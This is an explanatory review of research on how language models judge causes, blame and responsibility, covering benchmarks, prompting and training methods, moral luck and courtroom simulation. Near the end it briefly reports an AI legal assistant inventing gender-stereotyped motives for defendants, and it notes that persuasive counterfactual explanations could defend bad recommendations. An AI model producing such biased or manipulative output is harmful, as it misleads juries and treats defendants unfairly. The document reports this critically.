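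### Testing models on philosophers' puzzles

Philosophers often compare definitions of causation using neuron diagrams, which David Lewis popularised. Each circle in a diagram either fires or doesn't, and can make other circles fire or stop them from firing. In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) turned 25 of these diagrams into text. They asked language models whether the last circle fires and what caused it to fire or not.

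| Model | Causes fully right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (tested 2023–24) | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (2025) | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 2 | 11 | 12 |

GPT-3.5 had found all the causes in only one diagram. In 2025, the researchers asked the three models for short answers naming only the earliest causes, so the models' scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's. The request for short answers may also explain why o3-mini did so badly.

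GPT-4 correctly predicted whether the last circle would fire in 23 of the 25 diagrams, so it usually followed the chain of events better than it identified causes. In one diagram, C makes E fire through D and also prevents A from activating a circle that would stop E. GPT-4 counted both A and C as causes of E's firing, although A could only have prevented it.

Some of GPT-4's other mistakes had nothing to do with disputed definitions. Philosophers often argue about a diagram in which C both creates and removes a threat to E. Vervoort and Nikolaev think C is therefore not a cause of E. GPT-4 wrongly concluded that E doesn't fire, so it never addressed whether C was a cause.

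GPT-4 got six of nine selected diagrams right and seven of the other 16. Eight of the nine come from a standard book on causation by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall. All the models did worse on the largest diagrams, which philosophers haven't discussed. Size therefore seems to have caused more errors than controversy did, although GPT-4's training data may also have included the famous examples.

The models' scores depend on who decides which answers are correct. Vervoort and Nikolaev used Paul and Hall's verdicts where they existed and their own judgment elsewhere. They also developed a definition of causation that reproduces all of these verdicts. They suspect that most people would do no better than the models, but they didn't test this. Where specialists disagree, an answer marked wrong may be one that other specialists would accept.

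*Chain Versus Common Cause* (Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues, 2024) found that even when a causal structure is simple and fully stated, people's judgments can depend on parts of it that should make no difference. Some of the 323 participants read that high interest rates lead to loan defaults, which lead to inflation. Others read only that loan defaults lead to inflation, or that defaults lead separately to inflation and to something else. All of them rated how likely defaults are to lead to inflation. This link was the same in every version, but people rated it 7 to 9 points higher out of 100 when defaults were in the middle of a chain. The evidence is modest, since a Bayesian analysis of the same comparisons favoured neither an effect nor its absence.

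GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a model called Luminous also rated the link highest when it was in the middle of a chain, at 68 on average. But they gave it an average of 65 when defaults had two separate effects and 55 when it appeared alone, while people made no clear distinction between those two cases. The models' preference for chains depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are. GPT-4 showed no preference at a temperature of zero, and the models resembled people most at temperatures between 1 and 1.9.

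Someone who carries out another person's order is also the middle link in a chain, so the same bias might contribute to the extra blame people gave hired killers. But Keshmirian and colleagues didn't ask about blame.

### When everybody or nobody is at fault

Users of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had one model rewrite 2,939 of these stories in 11 ways each, without changing the central conflict. They then asked four others, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, who was at fault.

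Small changes to the story, such as a different time of day, altered 7.5% of verdicts, no more than the roughly 8% that changed when the models were given the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, for example by replacing "I" with "the main person", altered 24.3% of verdicts. The likelihood of a change also depended on the original verdict.

| Original verdict | Share of verdicts that changed |
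|---|---|
| Nobody at fault | 54.0% |
| Everybody at fault | 50.6% |
| Only the narrator at fault | 29.8% |
| Only the other person at fault | 8.9% |

These rates may not be exact, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It also gives 30.2% for "nobody at fault", and it reports an overall rate of 12.4%, while the rates in the table imply at least 18%, given that the other person alone was at fault in 55.6% of the original verdicts. The ranking is more reliable than the rates, because "nobody at fault" was also the least stable verdict and "only the other person" the most stable when the instructions were changed instead of the story.

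In one story, a man makes tea for his girlfriend, who often becomes very anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asks for Earl Grey, he asks whether she is sure, and she feels judged. Three of the four models returned the verdict that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four returned the verdict that he was at fault. The edit didn't change what he did to his girlfriend, though a reader might reasonably take the new ending as a sign of his attitude.

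Verdicts also depended on how the question was asked. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts on the unaltered stories. When models received only the story, with no instruction to assign fault, the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Changing the instructions altered 19.4% of the verdicts from four models that write out long chains of reasoning, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so these models were not clearly more stable. Their verdicts agreed less often across instructions when their written reasoning included double-checking a conclusion, probably because the hardest stories prompted the most checking.

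These results show that verdicts of shared or absent fault are fragile in the models tested, but not that causal ambiguity is the reason. In the tea story, it is clear what the man did and how it affected his girlfriend, and the only question is whether it was wrong. "Nobody at fault" is also a borderline verdict, since a slightly harsher reading would move it into another category. Because no people judged the rewritten stories, we don't know how often human verdicts would have changed.

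### Disagreement among people, confidence in models

People often disagree about hard moral cases, and a model that always gives the majority's answer hides that disagreement. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, how much they drank or how many family members depended on them. The researchers gave each model the full set 60 times.

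About 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) for the eight models. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it fairly often but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models but less than people. Offering "I need more information" or "both patients deserve the kidney" instead made little difference overall.

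In a separate set of choices between patients, the models closely matched people when more than 90% of people agreed. When people were divided, most models often chose the patient that only a minority of people chose. The models gave confident answers in these cases, which people found hardest.

Comparing one model with many people may seem unfair, because a single person asked the same question 60 times would also tend to repeat one answer. Dickerson and colleagues reply that if many people consult the same model, they will all get its one answer. This is a good reason to care that the model's answers vary less than people's, but it doesn't show that the model is any more certain than a typical person. In *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer 2026), a university news article about the research, Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin flip because they don't want to be responsible for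 the decision, so refusing to choose isn't always a sign of uncertainty.

Researchers trained four small open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The training made the models flip the coin more often, but over 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. The models also still chose a patient in over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

Models avoid random choices in some cases but not all. When Hosseini and colleagues later asked newer models about a patient whose own habits had contributed to the illness, most chose the recipient at random. Both the models and the choices they were given had changed, so it is unclear which made the difference.

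The ambiguity in these kidney choices is moral, not causal. Everyone knows that one patient will benefit and the other will go without, but people disagree about who should get the kidney. A model that is overconfident about these choices might still recognise when a story leaves out information needed to tell who caused a fire.

### How to test for causal ambiguity alone

There is direct evidence that most of the models Dettki and colleagues tested stuck to the stated causes more than people did, that GPT-5.2 left too many counterfactual questions open, and that GPT-4 misidentified causes in diagrams whose outcome it had predicted correctly. But none of these tests asked about blame. The tests that did ask about fault or who should benefit used stories in which the causal facts were mostly clear. It is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, that models assign blame too confidently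 when a story leaves the causal structure open.

A direct test could use the two arsonists and change only what the story says about the forest. Chockler and Halpern's formulas give a prediction for each version. If someone thinks there is a probability q that both matches were needed, each arsonist's degree of blame is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/2.

| What the story says | Predicted degree of blame for each arsonist |
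|---|---|
| Both matches were needed | 1 |
| Either match was enough | 1/2 |
| Nobody knows which, and both are equally likely | 3/4 |
| Nothing | Between 1/2 and 1, depending on what the reader assumes |

People and models would judge whether the forest would have survived without the first man's match, how far he caused the fire and how much he is to blame. They could also answer that the story doesn't give enough information. The researchers would vary the order of the options and reverse what "yes" means, so that a preference for one position or word doesn't affect the results. They would also need many newly written stories, since models may already know the arsonist story.

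A model that silently assumes one structure would answer the last version as it answers one of the first two, with no more variation and no request for information. A model that hedges too much would ask for information even when the story states that both matches were needed. People's blame ratings may not match the formula, so it is important to compare how much people and models change their answers between versions.

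The norm effect could reveal which causal structure readers assume without asking them. In half of the stories, the first man would have permission to light a fire, and in the other half he would be breaking a rule. Icard and colleagues found that breaking a rule makes someone seem more of a cause if both people's actions were needed, and less of one if either was enough. If a model shows this reversal when the structure is stated, the direction of the effect when it is unstated would indicate which structure the model's answers are based on. Adding versions in which the structure is clear but people dispute the rule would show whether a model handles moral ambiguity differently from causal ambiguity.

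## Does teaching a model the theory improve its judgments?

After a language model has worked out what happened in a story, it still has to reach a verdict, and a theory of causation could help it do so. Researchers have tried giving language models such a theory, prompting them to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and training them on counterfactual questions with known answers. An older approach uses no language model and computes blame from a model learned from people's decisions.

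### A list of facts and a rule

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, describe HCR-Reasoner, a program that combines a language model with the Halpern-Pearl definition and findings from psychology. They tested it on HCR-Bench, 1,093 short stories, each with a yes-or-no question about whether something in the story caused the outcome.

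The collection began with 187 questions from an earlier benchmark, whose answers came from experiments with people. The researchers removed duplicates, questions about intention and stories with missing information, which left 133. They made 30 more by asking about a different event in the same story. GPT-4o then rewrote 155 of these 163 stories six times each, with new settings and details but the same causal facts.

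For every event, the researchers recorded whether it happened and in what order. For every candidate cause, they also recorded five facts:

- Necessary: the outcome would not have happened without it.
- Sufficient: it would have brought about the outcome whatever the other candidate causes had been.
- Actual cause: it meets the Halpern-Pearl definition.
- Abnormal: it broke a norm of frequency or conduct.
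- Deliberate: someone did it, or failed to act, knowing that it could end badly.

HCR-Reasoner works in three stages. The language model first extracts the events from the story, then infers the five facts about each candidate cause. The program then applies a fixed rule to those facts.

| The event is | Did it cause the outcome? |
|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | Yes |
| Sufficient but not necessary | Depends on when it happened compared with the other sufficient events. If they happened together, yes if none of the others is more responsible, going by norms and intentions |
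| An actual cause but not sufficient | Yes if it was abnormal or deliberate. Otherwise, yes only if its timing makes it more responsible than all the others |
| Neither sufficient nor an actual cause | No |

The second row is meant for preemption and overdetermination. Zhang and colleagues explain that the earliest sufficient event is the cause, but their printed algorithm picks the latest one.

### The unoiled machine

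Janet works in a factory's maintenance department and is responsible for oiling the machines. Kate works in human resources and also knows how to oil the machines, but it isn't her job, even if Janet fails to do it. One day Janet forgets to oil an important machine. Kate notices and doesn't oil it either, and a few days later it breaks down. Did Kate's failure to oil the machine cause the breakdown?

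Let J = 1 if Janet oils the machine, K = 1 if Kate does and B = 1 if it breaks down. Then

B = (1 − J) × (1 − K).

Neither woman oiled the machine (J = 0, K = 0), so it broke down (B = 1). Either woman could have prevented the breakdown, so each omission was necessary. Neither omission was sufficient, because the other woman could still have oiled the machine.

| | Janet's omission | Kate's omission |
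|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficient | No | No |
| Actual cause | Yes | Yes |
| Abnormal | Yes | No |
| Deliberate | No | Yes |

Both omissions fall under the third row of the rule. Kate's counts as a cause because she knew that nobody had oiled the machine, and Janet's because oiling it was her job. The benchmark's answer is also that Kate's omission was a cause. On Sarah McGrath's view it would not be, because Kate had no duty to act.

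The third row works less well when nobody broke a norm or acted deliberately. HCR-Bench includes a version of the gardeners' story in which Alex mistakenly tells Benni that the approved fertiliser is in the green can. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly, it answered that Benni caused the plants to dry out, because they would have been fine without what he did. With HCR-Reasoner, Claude gave the expected answer, that he did not, because Alex's mistake came earlier than Benni's use of the can. This is an odd reason, since Benni's excuse is that Alex misled him. In another story, a man slips and knocks over a lamp, which damages a water pipe. The model judged the slip most responsible because it came later than the other events. The program leaves these comparisons to the language model, which evidently used timing in opposite ways.

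The rule also leaves out some of what psychologists have found. People saw Sue as less of a cause of her and Bill owning the bookends when Bill had stolen his, but the third row doesn't include whether someone else broke a rule.

### Where the gain comes from

HCR-Reasoner improved the score of every model the researchers tested. To see which stage helped, they also let the models answer after the first or second stage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models. Always answering yes would score 53.8%.

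| Model | Asked directly | After extracting events | After also inferring facts | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.77 | 62.31 | 64.32 | 71.82 |
| GPT-4o | 58.65 | 58.28 | 58.46 | 68.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.68 | 58.83 | 60.93 | 70.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.09 | 58.28 | 58.92 | 69.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.87 | 64.41 | 67.98 | 67.52 |

Inferring the facts raised GPT-4's score by about half a point, and the rule added 7.5 points. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, gained less than two points from the first two stages and almost eleven from the rule. Only the open Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 models got much of their gain from the earlier stages. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step lowered its score slightly, to 62.49%. For most of these models, then, the theory helped because a program applied it. The comparison doesn't test models that are given the rule in words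 and apply it without the program, so it doesn't show whether a model can learn to use the theory itself.

Zhang and colleagues also used the rule in making the test, to check that the recorded facts for each rewritten story led to the expected answer. All 930 stories passed. A program that infers those facts correctly and applies the same rule should therefore get nearly all of these stories right. A program based on a different theory might lose points even for answers that people would agree with.

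Each rewritten story kept the expected answer of the original, on the assumption that people would judge both alike, and no new experiments were run to get these answers. The researchers read 310 of the rewritten stories and found only two with missing information, but this doesn't show how other people would answer.

The original 187 questions are a fairer test because their answers do come from people. On these, HCR-Reasoner raised GPT-4's score from 66.84% to 75.51% and GPT-4o's from 62.35% to 74.12%. So the rewriting alone doesn't explain the gain. But most of these questions also went into HCR-Bench, so they don't show how well the rule would do on stories its designers had never seen.

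### Why people score so low

Four people answered 100 of the HCR-Bench stories and got between 60% and 69% right, with an average of 65.75%. On the original questions the average was 69.6%, though the best person scored 100%. Zhang and colleagues explain that these scores look low because the benchmark turns every set of opinions into a single yes or no, even when people split 51 to 49. On such a story, a person chosen at random has only a 51% chance of being marked right.

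The score therefore measures how well someone predicts the majority answer. GPT-4 with the rule does this better than the average person, but that doesn't make it a better judge of causes, because someone in a 49% minority hasn't made a mistake. For the rewritten stories, a low human score could also mean that some of the expected answers are wrong. Scoring models against the proportion of people who said yes would avoid part of the problem.

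### Did GPT-4 use the theory?

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much getting each fact right contributed to a correct final answer. In the rule, necessity mainly determines which row applies, while actual causation should matter for the verdict. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, with a large contribution from necessity and little from actual causation. Zhang and colleagues suspect it took a shortcut. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the pattern the researchers expected.

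This fits Claude's direct answer about Benni, which also relied on the but-for test. But the estimates can't easily separate the two facts, because everything that passes the but-for test is also an actual cause, and a model that gets one right will usually get the other right. GPT-4 also scored highest, so if it did take a shortcut, the benchmark didn't penalise it.

HCR-Bench tests only causal judgments, and a model that identifies causes as people do may still assign blame differently. In the kidney stories, Hosseini and colleagues found that models agreed with people about responsibility but were much less likely to say that the patients were at fault. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives models separate tasks for responsibility and blame and labels the steps in between. It draws on psychological theories in which mitigating circumstances can reduce blame even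 though the person is still responsible. A rule for blame would need facts about such circumstances, which the five facts in HCR-Bench mostly leave out.

### Prompting a model to ask "what if?"

An earlier and simpler idea was to have the model raise the alternatives itself. Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* with Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Each question in the test they used describes two short scenarios, such as driving very fast on a racetrack and driving very fast in the suburbs. The model has to say which, if either, is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards.

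Their method has five steps. The model poses counterfactual questions about each scenario, answers them, writes several summaries of whether the person did something wrong, chooses the best one and finally answers the original question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last two columns, the prompt included five worked examples written by the researchers.

| Method | No examples | Five examples | Five examples, majority of five answers |
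|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57.09 | 68.04 | 64.25 |
| Step by step | 53.18 | 75.31 | 78.55 |
| Counterfactual questions | 66.15 | 72.74 | 80.45 |

Without examples, the counterfactual questions improved the answers considerably, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning made them worse. With examples, most of that advantage disappeared, and the counterfactual questions did worse than step-by-step reasoning unless the researchers took a majority vote.

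It is also doubtful that counterfactual reasoning produced the gain. In one scenario, the speaker cut many children's hair last week. The model generated questions about why the speaker did this, whether it was justified and whether the children were happy with the result. These are sensible questions, but they are about missing background, not what would have happened otherwise. The method may have worked because it led the model to identify gaps in the scenario. Ma and colleagues tested only one model on one task, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

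### Computing blame from a learned model

To calculate Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness, somebody has to supply probabilities and costs. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, estimated both from records of people's decisions. Each record contains the circumstances, the decision and, where available, the outcome. Their program uses these records to learn a circuit that can compute probabilities quickly.

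The blame formula needs the probability of an outcome φ after an intervention on the action. Records show only what followed when people chose the action for themselves. Hammond and Belle bridge the gap with

P(φ under A ← a) = sum over x of P(φ | a, x) × P(x),

where x is a full description of the circumstances. This is valid if the description includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If doctors operate mainly on healthier patients and nobody records patients' health, surgery will look safer than it is, and the program will blame surgeons too little.

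The program infers what people value by assuming that they choose an option more often when they expect it to turn out better. In one of the three tests, over 1,000 people played a game about assigning tasks to workers. The researchers found no clear relationship between how often players used a strategy and how happy they were with the results. They suggest that the players may not have had time to learn which strategies worked. Whatever the reason, a program that infers values from how often people choose something will treat a common mistake as a preference.

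Another test used 360 answers about trolley problems in which a switch works 60% of the time. In one query, 100 people are on the main track, and the agent can't tell whether the people on the side track are strangers or the agent's family.

| Probability that the family is on the side track | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the family's deaths, if the agent uses the switch | 0.264 | 0.554 |
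| Blame for the 100 deaths, if the agent does nothing | 0.153 | 0.110 |

Both rows change in the expected direction. But with a switch that works 60% of the time, flipping it raises the probability of the family's death by at most 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 in the first case and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the second. The formula can't assign more blame than that, so the learned probabilities must have been too high, probably because there were so few answers to learn from.

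Hammond and Belle checked that blame was zero where it should be and higher where expected, but they didn't compare any of these scores with human judgments of blame. They acknowledge that a better test would need an extensive survey. Their work shows that a program can fill in the formula from data, but not that the results match human judgments.

### Training on counterfactual questions

Whether language models need training depends on what they lack. The checker rejected verdicts that conflicted with a model's own reasoning, and Chang interprets its results as a sign that many errors come from how models answer rather than from a lack of causal knowledge. Other tests, however, have found a skill that models lacked.

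Judging what would have happened often requires working out a hidden fact from what did happen. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this with short computer programs that use a hidden number r. If the input x is above 15, one program returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the program returned −4 for x = 10, and a model has to say what it would have returned for x = 20. Since r − 10 = −4, r must be 6, so the answer is 6 × 20 = 120. If the question states that r = 6, the model only has to run the program again with the new input. Vashishtha and colleagues note that many earlier tests were of this easier kind and so made models look better at counterfactual reasoning than they were.

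When the models had to infer the hidden number, the accuracy of strong models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 25–40%. The researchers then trained smaller models on programs with simple if-else conditions, using two methods. In one, a model learned to copy a stronger model's written solutions. In the other, reinforcement learning, it tried many solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave exactly the right answers.

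| Test programs | Before training | Copying solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| Loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Copying worked well on familiar programs but made the model slightly worse on programs with loops. Reinforcement learning helped on all four and also on maths problems in ordinary language, although 8.1% is still very low. To find out why, the researchers had o4-mini rate the models' written reasoning. It rated the models trained with reinforcement learning highest for inferring the hidden number before changing the input, and attributed many of their remaining errors to arithmetic. These ratings call for some caution because o4-mini often failed the same problems.

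In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the same two kinds of training on questions about causal diagrams with probabilities. They found that reinforcement learning generalised better only for some combinations of model size and question type, and only if the model was already fairly competent.

Judgments of causation also require a model to combine its answers. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which Dave is happy at a party if Anna and Bill are both happy or if he gets at least ten candies. Suppose all three are happy and Dave got only three candies. To tell whether Anna's happiness was necessary for Dave's, a model has to recognise both that Dave is happy and that he wouldn't be if Anna weren't. A model that always gets one of these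 right and the other wrong scores 50% on the separate questions but never reaches the right conclusion about necessity.

Hüyük and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Phi-3 mini, on pairs of questions and rewarded it for getting the relationship right. They tested this on breast cancer treatment, faults in power lines and a school maths problem. On the causal relationship used in training, the model misjudged necessity and sufficiency about half as often as before. When it had learned that A affects B and B affects C, it also got better at judging how A affects C. But when the researchers asked about a different effect of the same cause, it made 80% more of these errors than before training.

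None of these three studies included questions about blame. A model that learned to infer a hidden number might also get better at working out whether a patient would have survived, but that remains to be tested.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model might also pick up counterfactual inference from examples it sees while answering, without further training on the particular problem. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied this in small networks with the same design as GPT-2, an early language model. The networks dealt only with numbers, which followed the equation

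y = βx + u.

β is the same throughout a prompt, while u differs from one example to the next. The network sees a series of pairs (x, y) and has to say what y would have been in one of them if x had been different. Suppose that β = 2 and the chosen pair is x = 3, y = 7. Then u = 1, and with x = 5, y would have been 11. The network isn't told β or u, so it has to infer β from the whole series and u from the chosen pair.

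The networks learned to do this, and with enough examples their error came close to the lowest possible. They needed attention, the mechanism that lets a network use information from earlier in the prompt, and a version without it learned nothing useful. Networks did better when the same total number of attention units was spread over more layers, and when the training data was more varied. They could also do this for simulated populations of predators and prey, in which each number depends on earlier ones.

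This shows that the type of network behind language models can learn counterfactual inference, but not that a chatbot uses it when someone asks who is to blame. The mathematical result behind the experiments also covers only cases where the observation reveals the hidden value exactly, as y = 7 reveals u = 1. A patient's death after treatment 2 doesn't reveal whether the patient would have recovered untreated, so a model could give at most a probability.

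## Should a machine reproduce human judgments of blame and harm?

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń use a story to study how much people blame someone for bad luck. Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection before, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. A machine could do any of three jobs in such a case. It could predict for Ms Russel's insurer how harshly a jury would judge her, advise the jurors, or run the farm and decide for itself whether to put up barriers.

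The insurer should want a program that reproduces people's judgments, including the mistaken ones, because it needs to know if jurors are likely to blame Ms Russel unfairly. But a program that predicts one set of judgments well may get another wrong. In *Which Matters More* (2025), people who judged someone else for a minor harm gave more weight to intention than to outcome (0.53 compared with 0.35). When the harm was severe, the two weights were about equal (0.33 and 0.38).

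It is less obvious that an adviser should tell jurors what they would have thought anyway, or that a machine running a farm should act on the judgments people would make.

### Reasons to agree with people

One reason for a machine to reproduce human judgments is that people can follow an explanation that resembles their own reasoning. If people judge causes by simulating alternatives, as Gerstenberg argues in Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), a machine that explains its verdicts the same way gives them reasoning they can check.

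Counterfactual explanations may also sway people. Byrne describes experiments in which an AI system recommended one of two programs and explained that earlier outcomes would have been worse with the other. Between a third and nearly a half of participants switched to the system's choice. A causal explanation, that earlier outcomes had been good because of the recommended program, did not seem to have this effect. A system could use counterfactual explanations just as well to defend a bad recommendation.

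Another reason to reproduce human judgments is legitimacy, since people may more readily accept a verdict they could have reached themselves, or a machine that behaves as they expect. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (2021) suggests building guilt into artificial agents, because in its models guilt steers agents towards acceptable behaviour and improves cooperation. This is a good argument for making machines predictable, but a machine can be predictable without copying every human judgment. Criminal law doesn't copy them all either. For example, it doesn't hold a hired killer more responsible than the person who hired him, though people blame the killer more.

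The law does sometimes refer to ordinary judgment. Cheung and colleagues quote *Stapley v. Gypsum Mines*, in which the court held that causation "must be decided as a properly instructed and reasonable jury would decide it". Such a jury may disagree with twelve actual jurors, so a machine that matches people may not meet the court's test. Negligence, for example, depends on the risk that a reasonable person would have seen beforehand. Jurors who judge the risk by what happened later misapply that standard, and so does a machine that imitates them.

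### Blame for bad luck

Kneer and Skoczeń gave the flood story two endings. In one, the river stayed low all season. In the other, an unforeseen storm flooded the lodgings and killed a worker and his two children. The farmer, Ms Russel, made the same decision with the same information in both. Of 169 participants who each read one ending, those who read about the deaths blamed her more, by 0.70 standard deviations. Another 84 people read both endings side by side, each with a different farmer, and the difference in blame was 0.49 standard deviations.

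The table compares this with another of their stories, about a man who speeds through a junction, and with three stories from other work. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery used stories about a parent who leaves a toddler alone by a full bath and a toymaker who doesn't test his paint for lead. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, Skoczeń (2023) used one about a botanist who poisons a neighbour's tree, regrets it and applies an antidote, which may or may not work.

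| Story | Effect of outcome on blame, one ending read | Both endings read | Share who blamed both people equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.70 | 0.49 | Over 60% |
| Junction | 0.52 | Below 0.28 | 86% |
| Bath | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Toys | 0.33 | 0.30 | 83% |
| Tree | 0.62 | 0.20 | 83% |

The effect on blame fell by two thirds in the tree story and hardly changed in the toy story. The effect on punishment fell more evenly, by 40% to 61%, but remained larger than the effect on blame, as it had been at the start. In every story, most people blamed the lucky and the unlucky person equally once they saw both, so the remaining difference in blame came from a minority. Only 48% to 64% thought both deserved the same punishment.

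Most of the effect on blame seems to come from hindsight. People who read that the toddler had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read that he was fine. When an accident seems more likely, the parent seems more negligent and so more to blame. In the flood story, these two steps accounted for nearly all of the effect on blame but only about a third of the effect on punishment.

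### Is it a mistake?

Kneer and Skoczeń argue that people make a mistake by their own standards when they let luck affect blame. Anyone who thought blame should depend on luck would still blame Ms Russel, the unlucky farmer, more than Ms Miller when shown both cases, and most people don't. About half of the participants did still want to punish Ms Russel more, so Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the ordinary idea of punishment takes outcomes into account, perhaps because punishment also serves to deter. But they suspect that part of the effect on punishment is also a mistake, since it shrinks so much when people can compare the cases.

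Nobes and colleagues (2023) also find that outcomes affect blame mainly through perceived negligence, but they consider whether this might be rational. A flood is some evidence that floods were likely. The side-by-side comparison can't rule this explanation out. The two farms are identical, so a flood at one is evidence about both, and a perfectly rational reader would judge the two farmers equally in the comparison but still judge a single farmer by her outcome. This is a strong reply to the claim that people reason badly, but it doesn't justify their verdicts in law, because Ms Russel could not have used evidence that didn't exist until the flood.

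The comparison may also push people towards consistency, since giving two different numbers for the same decision on one screen is awkward. The result may not hold everywhere, as *Moral luck in investment contexts* (2023) reports that people consciously find unprofitable investments less moral.

### Advising a jury and running a farm

Jurors are like people who read only one ending, because no jury sees both outcomes of the same act. Skoczeń gives the example of Smith, an Indiana man who stabbed his uncle twice in the chest, then wept and rushed him to hospital. The uncle survived, so Smith could ask for leniency for abandoning the crime. If the uncle had died, most American states would have given Smith no credit for the same remorse and the same drive to the hospital.

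An adviser trained on ordinary people's verdicts would reproduce the effect of luck on those verdicts. It would be more useful for the adviser to supply the missing comparison and leave the verdict to the jury. Kneer and Skoczeń tested three ways of helping people judge the flood story.

- Some participants estimated the probability of a flood before they learned the outcome. The effect on blame was 0.56, not reliably lower than the original 0.70.
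- Others read both possible endings and learned which had really happened. The effect was 0.48, compared with 0.94 for a new group who read only one.
- A third group read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. The effect was 0.38, although over half of them still rated the probability above 5%.

A machine could do either of the last two jobs. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that an expert's number is so influential that courts should choose carefully who provides it, and the same caution applies to a program. A program can also introduce prejudices that the jurors didn't have. *The biased co-counsel* (2026) describes an AI system that invented motives for defendants according to their gender, portraying women as vulnerable in their relationships and men as calculating opportunists.

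A machine that runs the farm has to choose before anyone knows whether the river will rise, so it can't copy judgments that depend on the outcome. But it could still learn them in training if its developers ask people to rate past decisions and show them how each one turned out. If the chance of a flood is 5%, about 1 in 20 decisions to skip the barriers will look terrible and the rest will look harmless, although all were equally risky. The developers could avoid this by hiding the outcomes from the raters. Even perfect agreement with people about blame would not determine what the machine should do. The language models agreed with people about how responsible kidney patients were, but allocated the kidney differently.

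### Reconstructing an accident for a court

In *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models* (2023) and a later version, *When AI meets counterfactuals* (2025), Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues discuss programs that could show a court what would have happened if something had been different. Such a program would use the available evidence of a road accident, such as camera footage, sound recordings and witness statements, to build a moving 3D reconstruction. It would then change something, such as the car's speed, and run the scene again. In 2023, separate programs could do parts of this, but no single system did all of it.

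The reconstruction could settle some factual disputes, such as how fast the car was going. Researchers can test it by leaving out one camera's footage and checking whether the program reproduces that footage, or by showing the program the first seconds of a video and comparing its prediction with the rest. People still need to interpret its evidence. The legal scholar Sabine Gless points out in the Max Planck Institute's *When Machines Become Witnesses* (2025) that a car's fatigue warning system can't recognise an animal crossing the road.

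The counterfactual step is harder to test because no camera recorded what didn't happen. It also requires a choice. To see how much can depend on it, suppose that a pedestrian steps out 24 metres in front of a car doing 40 mph. The limit is 30 mph, and most drivers on this street do 25. A car at speed v, whose driver takes t seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration a, needs a distance of

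v × t + v²/(2a)

to stop. Let t be 1 second and a be 7 metres per second squared.

| What the simulation changes | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The car hits the pedestrian at about 34 mph |
| The driver keeps to the 30 mph limit | The car hits the pedestrian at about 13 mph |
| The driver does 25 mph, like most people | The car stops after 20 metres |
| The pedestrian looks and waits | The car passes safely |

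All four simulations can model the physics perfectly. The driver's lawyer will show the second and fourth, and the pedestrian's lawyer will show the third. In the second, the answer also depends on which outcome is in question, because speeding did not affect whether there was a collision but may have determined whether the pedestrian was bruised or killed. If the driver had slowed down a mile earlier, the car would have arrived later and the pedestrian might already have crossed.

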